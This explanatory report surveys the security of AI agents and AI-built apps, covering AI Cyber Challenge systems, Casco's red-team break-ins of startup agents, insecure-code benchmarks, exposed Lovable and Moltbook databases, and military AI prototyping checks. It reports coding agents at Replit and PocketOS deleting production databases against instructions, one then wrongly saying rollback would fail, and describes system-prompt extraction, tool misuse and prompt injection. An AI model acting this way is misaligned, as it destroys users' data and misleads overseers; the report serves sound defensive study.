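Long unattended runs exposed poor resource control that a demonstration of a few minutes would not have revealed. Zhang and colleagues consider stability the main reason for the gaps in the final scores. One challenge, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably helped stall two leading systems. Another system stopped permanently after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

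### Running the systems elsewhere

DARPA (2024) told finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge that they had to release their systems under an open-source licence to compete and accept prizes. Four systems were public on the day of the results, 8 August 2025, and the others followed. DARPA and its partner agency for health research also offered $1.4 million for putting the technology to use. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that teams had to show they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure projects to get this money.

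*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year later. This is a little harsh, since the paper also lists three systems with a version that runs on a single machine and a fourth with instructions for running it on one. But it describes the winner, Atlantis, well. That system needed more than 20 Azure machines and made direct calls to Azure to add more, and the contest's Azure environment had been shut down.

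Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a platform that runs such systems on one ordinary machine, and moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts onto it. They replaced the calls to the contest's scoring service, the cloud software that managed the machines, and the way Atlantis prepared each program for analysis. They left out some secondary components but kept the main bug-finding methods almost unchanged. The work took about eight person-days. Most of the researchers were at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, so an outside group would probably need longer.

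They then ran the resulting system on eight open-source projects, limiting each to 24 hours and $50 of model use. It found ten unknown bugs, three of them severe. By the time of publication, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not responded to the other six. So the core of a contest system can be useful elsewhere, at least when experts move it and check its findings.

### Which controls stayed behind

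Some of the controls around Atlantis were part of the product, and others came with the event:

| Control | During the contest | On OSS-CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on model spending | Fixed credits for each team, plus the team's own tracking code | A dollar budget for each system, after which the platform refuses further model calls |
| Isolation | Azure machines reserved for the contest | Containers with fixed processor and memory limits and separate networks |
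| Automatic patch tests | Built into each team's system | A shared service that rebuilds the software and reruns the crash and the tests |
| Human review of patches | By the organisers, after the contest | By the researchers, before they sent patches to maintainers |

Isolation depended most on the contest's infrastructure. Chin and colleagues point out that anyone running several of these systems on one machine has to recreate the limits the cloud had provided. Otherwise one system can exhaust the memory or overspend. They note that a single run without a budget can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

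The replacements may not be enough for general use. Chin and colleagues separated the networks mainly to prevent technical conflicts and keep comparisons between systems fair. Someone who runs such an agent on code written by strangers also has to consider prompt injection. The planted flaws tested whether agents could repair software, not whether an attacker could take over the agents.

The systems did not include human review. The contest rules excluded it while the systems ran, the organisers provided it afterwards, and the researchers did it themselves when they sent patches to real projects. A company that let one of these systems apply its own patches would have the automatic tests but no human reviewer.

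A hackathon agent can similarly depend on its event. Like the shopping-cart demonstration that Kearns describes, it may be safe without an authorisation check only because it has a single user. It is no longer safe once the team, or somebody else who copies the code, connects it to real accounts. Chin and colleagues knew which parts of the contest's infrastructure they had to replace because Atlantis would not run without them, but an agent still runs without an authorisation check, so its developers may not notice that it needs one.

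## How secure are the agents and apps that startups put online?

Agents and apps with missing authorisation checks reach real users. In April 2025 a security tester broke into 7 of the 16 agents that companies in one startup programme had put online, each in under 30 minutes. A month earlier, two employees of a rival company had found a similar fault in about one in ten apps built with Lovable, a vibe-coding service. Neither result gives a rate for startups in general, and both come from people with a commercial interest. In both cases, the faults were nearly always old web security problems rather than ones specific to language models.

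### The Y Combinator test

Rene Brandel runs Casco, a company that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses. Casco was in the spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator, an American startup accelerator, and it targeted other companies in the batch. In a conference talk, *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch’s AI agents* (Brandel, 2025), Brandel admits that Casco wanted "a splashy headline" for its launch. It picked the agents that were already live and set a 30-minute timer for each. Brandel first got the model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its list of tools, then looked for a tool to misuse. The written account, *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025), describes three of the seven break-ins.

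In the first, the agent had a tool that returned the messages of whichever user ID the model filled in. One valid ID was visible in the company's product video. Brandel used it to get that person's name, email address, documents and messages, along with further IDs that led to other records. The server checked that the request came from a logged-in user but not that the data belonged to that user. Kearns's shopping cart had the same fault, though less was at stake.

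The fix is to stop the model from choosing the user. The tool should have no user-ID parameter. Ordinary code should supply the logged-in user's identity, and the database should return only that person's records. Telling the model to respect other users' privacy is not enough, because access would still depend on the model.

Brandel asked several Y Combinator companies why they had built their agents this way, since they clearly knew how to build a web app. Brandel's explanation is that developers treat an agent like any other server program and give it the same wide permissions. Those permissions do less harm in an ordinary web app, where the developer's code determines which record to fetch. In an agent, that choice depends on how the model responds to text the user typed. Brandel advises treating the agent as a user, with no more access than the person it is working for.

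The second agent wrote and ran Python code. Its developers had restricted what the code could do, but they kept those restrictions in a file that the agent could rewrite. With the restrictions gone, Brandel could run any code on the machine. The machine also held a credential for the company's other cloud systems, and this credential gave access to the database with all the customers' data. Both the sandbox and least privilege had failed. With a narrower credential, the attacker would have gained little more than free computing power.

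Brandel recommends that startups use ready-made sandboxes, including one from another company in the batch, instead of building their own. Brandel prefers virtual machines, which each run their own operating system, and says that containers, which share one, provide no isolation at all. This is too strong, since containers stop many accidents, but they are a weaker barrier than virtual machines against someone trying to break out. A sandbox also needs a restricted network connection, or the code inside can reach the company's other systems.

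The third agent could create a database from a template that it downloaded from a private code repository, but the tool let users supply any address for the template. Brandel's written account and talk differ on what followed. Brandel wrote that a doctored template could have copied new customers' data to a place where the attacker could read it. In the talk, Brandel said the tool sent the company's repository password to the outside address, which gave access to the company's private code. Both accounts could be true of the same tool. A developer can prevent both problems by setting the address in code, or keeping a short list of permitted addresses, and making sure the tool sends credentials nowhere else.

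Security engineers had names for all three faults long before language models existed. Brandel lists them as insecure direct object references, bad sandboxes and server-side request forgery. The model contributed by revealing which tools existed and passing on whatever the tester asked for. In Warsaw, SplxAI's scanner looked for, among other safeguards, a guardrail that kept the system prompt secret. Such a guardrail would have slowed Brandel down but fixed none of the faults.

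The seven agents that were broken into make up 44 per cent of the 16 tested, but the true share of breakable agents in the batch may well be higher, because the other nine were tested for only half an hour each. The figure could also overstate the problem, since Casco sells such tests and chose what counted as a break-in. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the result, and Brandel doesn't describe the other four break-ins or how serious they were.

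The sample is also small. Even if the 16 agents had been chosen at random, the share of all startup agents with faults could be anywhere between about 20 and 70 per cent. The sample was not random, because it covered only publicly accessible agents from one batch of young companies. Agents sold only after a sales call may be safer, because large customers' security reviewers examine them, or less safe, because strangers never test them. Brandel says the affected companies have since fixed the faults, so the figure describes these products only as they were in April 2025.

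### When an AI writes the code

The founders in Brandel's test could build a secure web app but didn't apply the same habits when building agents. A founder who vibe-codes a product may have no such habits, and then security depends largely on what the model does without being asked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks first released in December 2025.

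The researchers started with more than 20,000 past security fixes in open-source software. For each one they used, they went back to the version just before the fix and removed the flawed feature. A model then wrote a request for that feature, describing what it should do but not how to make it safe. A coding agent had to write the feature from this request and the rest of the project, which averaged 236,000 lines.

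Each task has functional tests, which check that the feature works, and security tests, which come from the original fix and check for the flaw that the human developers had left in. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also reviewed the security tests by hand so that a safe solution wouldn't fail just because it was written differently from the original fix.

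Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of coding agent and model. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code, solving 106 tasks (57 per cent). Only 22 of those solutions (11.8 per cent of all tasks) were also secure, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Across the 12 combinations, the share of tasks solved securely ranged from 3.8 to 12.9 per cent.

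The researchers chose SusVibes tasks where a human developer had already made a security mistake, so the original developers would score zero on the security tests. The benchmark measures how often an agent avoids such known mistakes. The four-fifths figure therefore doesn't apply to all AI-written code, and it can't show whether agents write worse code than people do. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that existing benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison, and they built 105 further tasks in C and C++ to make one possible.

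Some flaws are also more serious than others. In one task, the agent wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The check worked, but it skipped a deliberate delay in some cases, so an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist. A startup with a hundred customers can tolerate that flaw for a while, but not one that lets anyone read any customer's messages.

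The agents in the main experiment already had a general reminder to consider security, so Zhao and colleagues tested two stronger instructions to write secure code on SWE-Agent with Claude. The first told the agent to pick the likely weaknesses for the task from a standard catalogue and then write the code with those in mind. Working solutions fell from 57 to 50 per cent, while secure ones rose from 11.8 to 14.5 per cent. The second specified the exact type of weakness to avoid. With this one, working solutions fell by only 1.6 points, and secure ones rose to 15.1 per cent.

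The loss of 7 points therefore comes from one particular method, not from security instructions in general. With that method, the agent produced 13 fewer working solutions but five more that were both working and secure. That is a small improvement for a team that wants both, though a difference of five tasks, with a single attempt at each, could be chance. The exact hint helped little, which is more worrying. Even when told which type of flaw to avoid, the agent produced a secure, working solution in only 28 of 186 tasks.

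### Results on 2026 models

The models in that experiment are now old, but Endor Labs, which sells code security, has been running newer ones on an extended version of SusVibes. It excludes tasks whose security tests require guessing an arbitrary detail, and gives no credit when an agent looks up or remembers the published fix. As in the original experiment, the agent gets only a general instruction to follow good security practice.

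| Coding agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

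Endor Labs tested Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and Fable 5.1 around the start of September. Over those six months, the highest share of solutions that worked barely changed, but the highest share that were secure more than doubled. When Endor Labs launched the ranking in the spring, the top secure score was 17.3 per cent, for Codex with GPT-5.4, and the company concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. The results at the time supported that conclusion, but the later results contradict it.

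Memorised fixes slightly complicate the comparison. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the company struck out 17 of Fable 5.1's solutions and 38 of Opus 5's. Nearly all of Fable's were struck out because the model had seen the real fix in training. Without this correction, Opus 5 would have come out ahead, at 46.4 per cent secure against Fable's 41.3 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that none of the solutions from OpenAI's model needed to be struck out.

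One task that only Fable 5.1 solved securely resembles the faults in Brandel's test. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, has an error log that can contain sensitive data. The original developers had let anyone on the network read it without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves such files, worked out that it skipped the login check, and made the log require a login. An agent that looked only at the feature it had to write would have missed this.

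Fable 5.1 still left the flaw in 89 of its 156 working solutions. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), also from Endor Labs, estimates the cost of finding the safe ones, which requires reading them all. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, while the model's whole run cost $672. Haynes compares accepting code because it passes its functional tests to flipping a coin. That is about right for these tasks, but the odds should be better for routine code, since most changes don't involve a known security pitfall. Endor Labs sells automated checking, so it has reason to emphasize the cost of manual review.

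SusVibes tasks are additions to large, established projects, whereas a startup usually begins with an empty folder. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In April 2026, Ong and Vikati had two coding agents build the same web app, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, and left the security decisions to the agents. They ran 33 attack tests on each of the 12 finished versions. The scores depended mostly on the web framework, not on which agent wrote the app. The result is tentative because the study covered only two agents, but it suggests that a founder who can't judge code might still make an app much more secure by starting from a framework with safe defaults.

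### What Lovable's apps exposed

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people build a website or app by describing it, so it makes many such choices for its customers. On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, looked at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users by changing one request.

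The cause was the way Lovable's apps store data. Many web apps have a server between the visitor and the database that controls what is fetched. Lovable's apps let the visitor's browser query the database directly, using a key that is public by design. The database is usually hosted by a company called Supabase. Row-level security protects the data through rules inside the database about which rows each user may read or change. Without those rules, anyone who has the key can read the whole table. The app looks the same either way, because it requests only the current user's rows.

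The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script on 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase. The script opened each app's homepage, noted the requests it sent to outside services, and tested whether each request could return everything instead of one user's data. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that this worked at 303 endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests) in 170 apps, or 10.3 per cent of those scanned. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

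The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it will have missed faults deeper inside the apps. It also couldn't distinguish tables that were meant to be public, so some of the 303 endpoints may be harmless. Palmer assumed that the showcase held Lovable's more polished apps, in which case the average app would be worse, but didn't test any others. Palmer's employer stood to gain from the result, but an engineer at another company, Palantir, also found the weakness in April and posted about the home addresses and personal debts it had exposed.

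By Palmer's account, Lovable publicly denied the first report, later acknowledged an email about the wider problem, and never gave a substantive answer to it. On 24 April the company released a security scan for its customers' apps. The scan checked only whether row-level security rules existed, so a rule that let everybody read everything would pass. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, the site restricted requests from logged-in users but not from people who hadn't logged in, and Palmer could add a customer record marked as paid.

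Lovable gave its customers mixed messages about security. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in April the company described sites built with it as "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while recommending a human review for sensitive data. In response to the disclosure in May, it said its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which reproduces the public record of the flaw, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the finding, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That argument is hard to reconcile with Lovable's promise, in the same April thread, to keep an app secure "even if you don’t know anything about security".

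Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, recommends rules that tie each row to its owner. Each rule covers a whole row, so a public username and a private payment record need separate tables. The alternative is to put a server between users and the database. Alex Stamos, SentinelOne's security chief, told Albergotti that giving users direct access to the database can be done correctly but that the odds of doing so are "extremely low".

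Later exposures involved app settings more than database rules. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that the security firm Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3 per cent, contained sensitive company data. Axios confirmed several, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. The researchers said that some of the tools made apps public unless their owners changed a setting, and that search engines had listed many of the apps.

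Replit and Base44 objected that a public app is not in itself a security flaw, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had published them on purpose. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. These are reasonable points, though a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, which Red Access also says it found, are unlikely to have been made public on purpose. The 1.3 per cent can't be read as an improvement on Palmer's 10.3 per cent, because Palmer counted databases that exposed more to strangers than they should have, while Red Access counted public items that looked confidential.

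By December 2025, Lovable had made both projects and their chats private by default, according to The Stack. But in February 2026, while reorganising its permissions, it accidentally reopened access to the chats of public projects.

### Moltbook

Most of the apps in these scans were not agents, but agents often keep their data in the same kind of database. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents, many running OpenClaw, post and comment. Its founder announced that AI had written all of the code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's Supabase database had no row-level security, ten months after Palmer reported the same omission in Lovable's apps. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone on the internet could read the keys to 1.5 million agent accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working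 credentials for other services.

Anyone could also change the data. This was more serious than vandalism on an ordinary forum because Moltbook's readers were agents with tools. A stranger could have added a prompt injection to a popular post for thousands of agents to read. Wiz altered one post to show that this kind of edit was possible. It doesn't report that anyone else had used the access, but it doesn't rule that out.

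Moltbook's team closed the gap in about three hours, over four rounds of fixes. The first fix protected three tables, including the one with the agents' keys, and the second protected private messages and some other tables. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts. After the third fix, it found more open tables, including one with another 29,000 email addresses. Each fix covered what people had noticed so far. If the database had refused all access by default, any tables the team overlooked would have stayed closed.

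### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes. It then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. The agent worked on the app with full access to the live data. According to SaaStr's own account of the episode, the agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and users could not discuss a plan with it without risking changes to their code.

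Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", as The Stack quotes Masad. It also announced a planning-only mode and better rollback. Separation is the most important of these changes because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions, provided the agent has no other route to the live database.

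PocketOS is a startup whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that in April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote out the safety rules it had broken, so it evidently had the rules but they had not stopped it.

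Railway's own account adds the technical causes. The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine, and Railway (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. Railway's designers had let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours only if they made it through the website. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that requests from programs went through an older route, built for scripts that do the same thing every time, which deleted data immediately.

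Three ordinary controls were therefore missing: a token limited to the task, backups that the same request could not delete, and a delay before deletion became final. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and added the delay, so deletions by programs, too, can now be undone for 48 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, it is also reconsidering how finely customers can limit a token's permissions. The delay protects every Railway customer, but it would not stop an agent from using the same token to copy or change data.

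At both Replit and PocketOS, the agent building the product did the damage, not the product itself. A startup whose app contains no AI is still exposed to an agent's mistakes if a coding agent can reach the live system.

### Why incidents give no rate

A count of such incidents depends heavily on which ones become public. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, while a customer may never find out that a stranger has read their messages. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories to an audience on X. Security companies look for well-known targets, because a flaw in Moltbook while it was being widely discussed attracts far more publicity than the same flaw in a booking app. Fortune (2026) covered Moltbook within two days of the fix.

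A rate also needs a denominator, which for the deletions would be the total hours that coding agents ran with write access to a production database. If those hours grew tenfold in a year and reported deletions only doubled, the agents would have become safer per hour of work, even though more deletions were reported. Incidents are just as hard to define. Palmer's 170 exposed apps share one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, so they could count as one incident or perhaps 170, depending on whether a researcher counted catalogue entries or affected companies.

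## What safety checks apply when military agents are prototyped quickly?

A prototype needs an official's permission before it can run on a US military network. Depending on its purpose, it may also need independent testing or a review as an autonomous weapon. Officials can postpone or waive parts of these checks, and since January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership has pushed them to do so more readily. The best-documented case is NGC2, an Army command system whose prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the contract was awarded. At about the same time, an Army security official warned that any authorised user could open all the system's data and that nothing recorded what users did.

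NGC2 is a network that runs many companies' applications, some of which use AI, so it is not an agent in the strict sense. The planning aids in the Air Force's DASH experiments, the other case with published numbers, recommend plans to commanders. Both are still useful evidence because an agent on a military network would depend on the same permissions, logs and reviews.

### From prototype contract to fielding

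A company can reach the US military through an accelerator, a prize contest such as the AI Cyber Challenge, or an open call for proposals. The Army used an open call for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The call stays open for two years so that the Army can keep adding new technology, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. By August 2025 the Army had signed two "other transaction" agreements for software prototypes, one with Anduril and one with Lockheed Martin. Such agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, but the product must still meet the security rules of the network it connects to.

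A programme moves from prototype to fielding through one or more of the Pentagon's acquisition pathways, which set its deadlines and paperwork. The software pathway has a planning phase and an execution phase, and small teams that include users, testers and cybersecurity experts deliver the product in steps. The "middle tier" pathway is for prototypes or proven products that can reach troops within five years, and the urgent pathway is for needs that the military must meet in under two years. NGC2 uses the software pathway for most of its software and a mix of other pathways for equipment.

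### Permission to run on a network

An authorisation to operate is an official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system on a military network. Assessors first check the system against a list of required security controls, and the official then judges the remaining risk.

An Army policy memo, U.S. Army (2025), covers one part of this process, the search for weaknesses in the software. An independent assessor reviews the findings and the team's plan to fix them. A team that can't carry out the search can request an exception by explaining the cost and the effect on the mission, and the Army decides based on the cybersecurity risk. So a hurried team already had a legitimate way to postpone this check a year before the Pentagon's new AI strategy. The request goes into the programme's plan of corrective actions, which at least puts the gap on record.

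The same memo supports a move to "continuous" authorisation. Traditionally, an official approves a particular version of the software, and a major change can require a new review. Under continuous authorisation, the official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without asking each time. This suits agents, because their models and instructions change often, but it makes automated tests much more important. If the tests don't check whether one user can read another's files, every update can go out with that security flaw.

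The government also runs its own cybersecurity tests during development. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, tells programmes to use the results in purchasing decisions, the authorisation, and planning later tests with troops. Postponing an early test therefore leaves less evidence for these decisions.

### Independent testing and weapons review

In operational testing, troops use a system under realistic conditions. The services run these tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them for programmes on a special list. The list had 173 programmes in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

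Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this office in May 2025. Military Times (2026) reports that its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and that contractor support had to end within seven days. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. Hegseth's order said some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials objected that the cut could remove independent oversight.

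The gap is widest for rapid prototypes. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff fear that the services could use this pathway to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes, though GAO doesn't report a case in which this happened. The services have their own testers, so the other 95 or so efforts may still have been tested, but by people who work for the service that wants the product.

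Some autonomous weapons need an additional review. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The directive was aimed at weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that only drafts plans or summarises reports. A planning agent can still influence who gets attacked if a commander accepts its suggestion without much thought.

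Voluntary guidance has also existed for early prototypes. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, published guidelines for responsible AI, with questions for planning, developing and deploying a system. One question was how the team would return to an earlier system if the new one failed. The unit said it had used the guidelines in its own projects, but using them is weak evidence that the resulting products were safer.

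### What the 2026 AI strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that lists several of these checks, including authorisations to operate and testing and certification, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Hegseth also wants officials to accept one another's authorisations more quickly, so that a system approved in one part of the department doesn't have to restart the process in another.

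Hegseth's justification is that military AI is a race. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," the memo reads. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Two of the strategy's seven lead projects concern agents: Agent Network, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Enterprise Agents, for office work. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Each project had six months to give its first users a demonstration. The department also wants to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This makes thorough testing difficult, because a new model can change how an agent behaves even if the rest of its code stays the same.

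The memo calls for monthly figures on deployment speed, along with measures of use and mission impact. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and impact. None of these metrics covers security. Most of the hackathon judging rules had a similar gap, and the consequences are likely to be similar. A project leader who spends a month restricting an agent's permissions will look slower and gain nothing in the ranking.

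The strategy doesn't abolish the checks, though. The board can't waive legal requirements, and Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper for programme managers, points out that the defence act for fiscal 2026 sets binding rules alongside the demand for speed. The memo also calls for "rapid and secure" development of office agents. How much has changed in practice depends on which requirements the board waives.

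### The Army's NGC2 prototype

The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one pool of data. It has four layers: the applications soldiers use, the shared data, the computing equipment, and the radio and satellite links. In July 2025 the Army announced a prototype agreement with a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company. *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes the agreement as a continuation of earlier experiments. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025, for Reuters) reports that it was worth $100 million and that the partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

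On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. Chiulli thought an adversary could well gain lasting access undetected. Anyone with an account could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance or need. The system did not log users' actions, so the Army could not have known whether anyone had misused that access. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed weaknesses.

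The open access resembles the fault Brandel found at a Y Combinator startup, where the server checked that users had logged in but not which records they were allowed to see. The mistake happened even though Anduril and its partners are far larger than that startup and their customer has strict rules for secret information. Chiulli thought a likely cause was an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

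The Army had meanwhile rated both NGC2 prototypes as low in technical risk, partly because it regarded Anduril's as a continuation of something it had already tried. The two ratings don't contradict each other, because a product that is easy to build can still be easy to break into.

Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may be true, but the complaint was about the system as a whole. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that the teams had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that one application still had some. The headline on Collins's article, which says the Army "immediately" resolved the risks, is therefore slightly overstated.

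Later statements by officials answer some of Chiulli's points better than others:

| Problem in the September 2025 memo | What officials or reporters said later |
|---|---|
| Every user could open all data | In October 2025 the Army was still working towards access rules based on labels attached to the data |
| No log of users' actions | By August 2026 monitoring tools watched applications for unusual behaviour, which is not the same as logging users |
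| Applications without an Army assessment | By August 2026 each one needed code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entry |
| Hundreds of possible weaknesses in the code | In October 2025 one application still had weaknesses to fix |

Access control takes longer than scanning an application, because a team has to specify who may see each piece of information and can't do that by patching a few programs. At an Army conference in October 2025, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the service's networks, was still asking how to tag and label data to protect it, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

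The later evidence about security comes mostly from the Army itself. It showed NGC2 to a small group of reporters in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, when the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams now scan software throughout its use, and that the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators examined it. Axios doesn't report what the investigators concluded, or whether users can still see more than their clearance allows.

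The Army seems to have added strong checks on incoming software within the first year, after a prototype had gone into testing without them. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to believe given Chiulli's memo.

Army testers' report on an exercise in January and February 2026 concluded that NGC2's main functions worked, but listed a review of its vulnerabilities among the subjects for future events, though Army Cyber Command had been assessing the system's defences alongside the exercises. According to The Washington Times (2025), Congress was considering a draft of the defence act in December 2025 that would hold back half of the development money until lawmakers had evidence that the system worked.

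On 29 July 2026 the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread to more units. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the division that tested Anduril's version, called it "functional but not optimized" in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the first corps in the wider rollout had received only the communication links and computing equipment. The data and application layers, which Chiulli was most concerned about, were to come later. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to start receiving all four layers in October.

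Funding for NGC2 has grown much faster than the public evidence about its security. In October 2026 Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to develop the shared data layer (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Nine companies received a further $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Every new application gives the Army more code to check. GAO's audit examined user needs, schedule and cost, so it doesn't settle whether the original faults are gone. It found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor a full cost estimate for its tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

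### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more about how well its prototypes perform than about how secure they are. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies build planning software in a short sprint. The Air Force then compares the software's "courses of action", or plans for dealing with a military problem, with those written by human staff.

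The second round, in 2025, concerned air strikes. The planners had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told a conference that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025), which is about 400 times as many plans per minute. He added that not all of the software's plans would work. The Department of War's official account gives a smaller multiple, 30 times as many options as human teams, and describes the software's accuracy as on par with theirs after only two weeks of development.

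The third round had more varied problems. One was to protect a disabled Navy ship that was drifting, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The results from Nellis Air Force Base are more favourable to the software, at least for the best system:

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for human staff | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time for software | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
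| Workable plans, human staff | About the same accuracy as the software | 48% |
| Workable plans, software | 70% in one reported case | 97% for the best system |

The 70 and 97 per cent in the last row do not show an improvement, because they come from different sets of problems. The system that scored 70 per cent also had a known fault, and the Air Force said that a single adjustment would have raised its score above 90. The 97 per cent is the best result, so comparing it with the 48 per cent for human staff in general overstates the software's advantage. A fairer test would compare the average system with the average team, or the best with the best.

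Still, 97 per cent workable plans is impressive for a system built in a short sprint, and the low human score shows that leaving planning to people isn't automatically safe. If these results hold up in realistic conditions, refusing to use such tools would lead to more bad plans.

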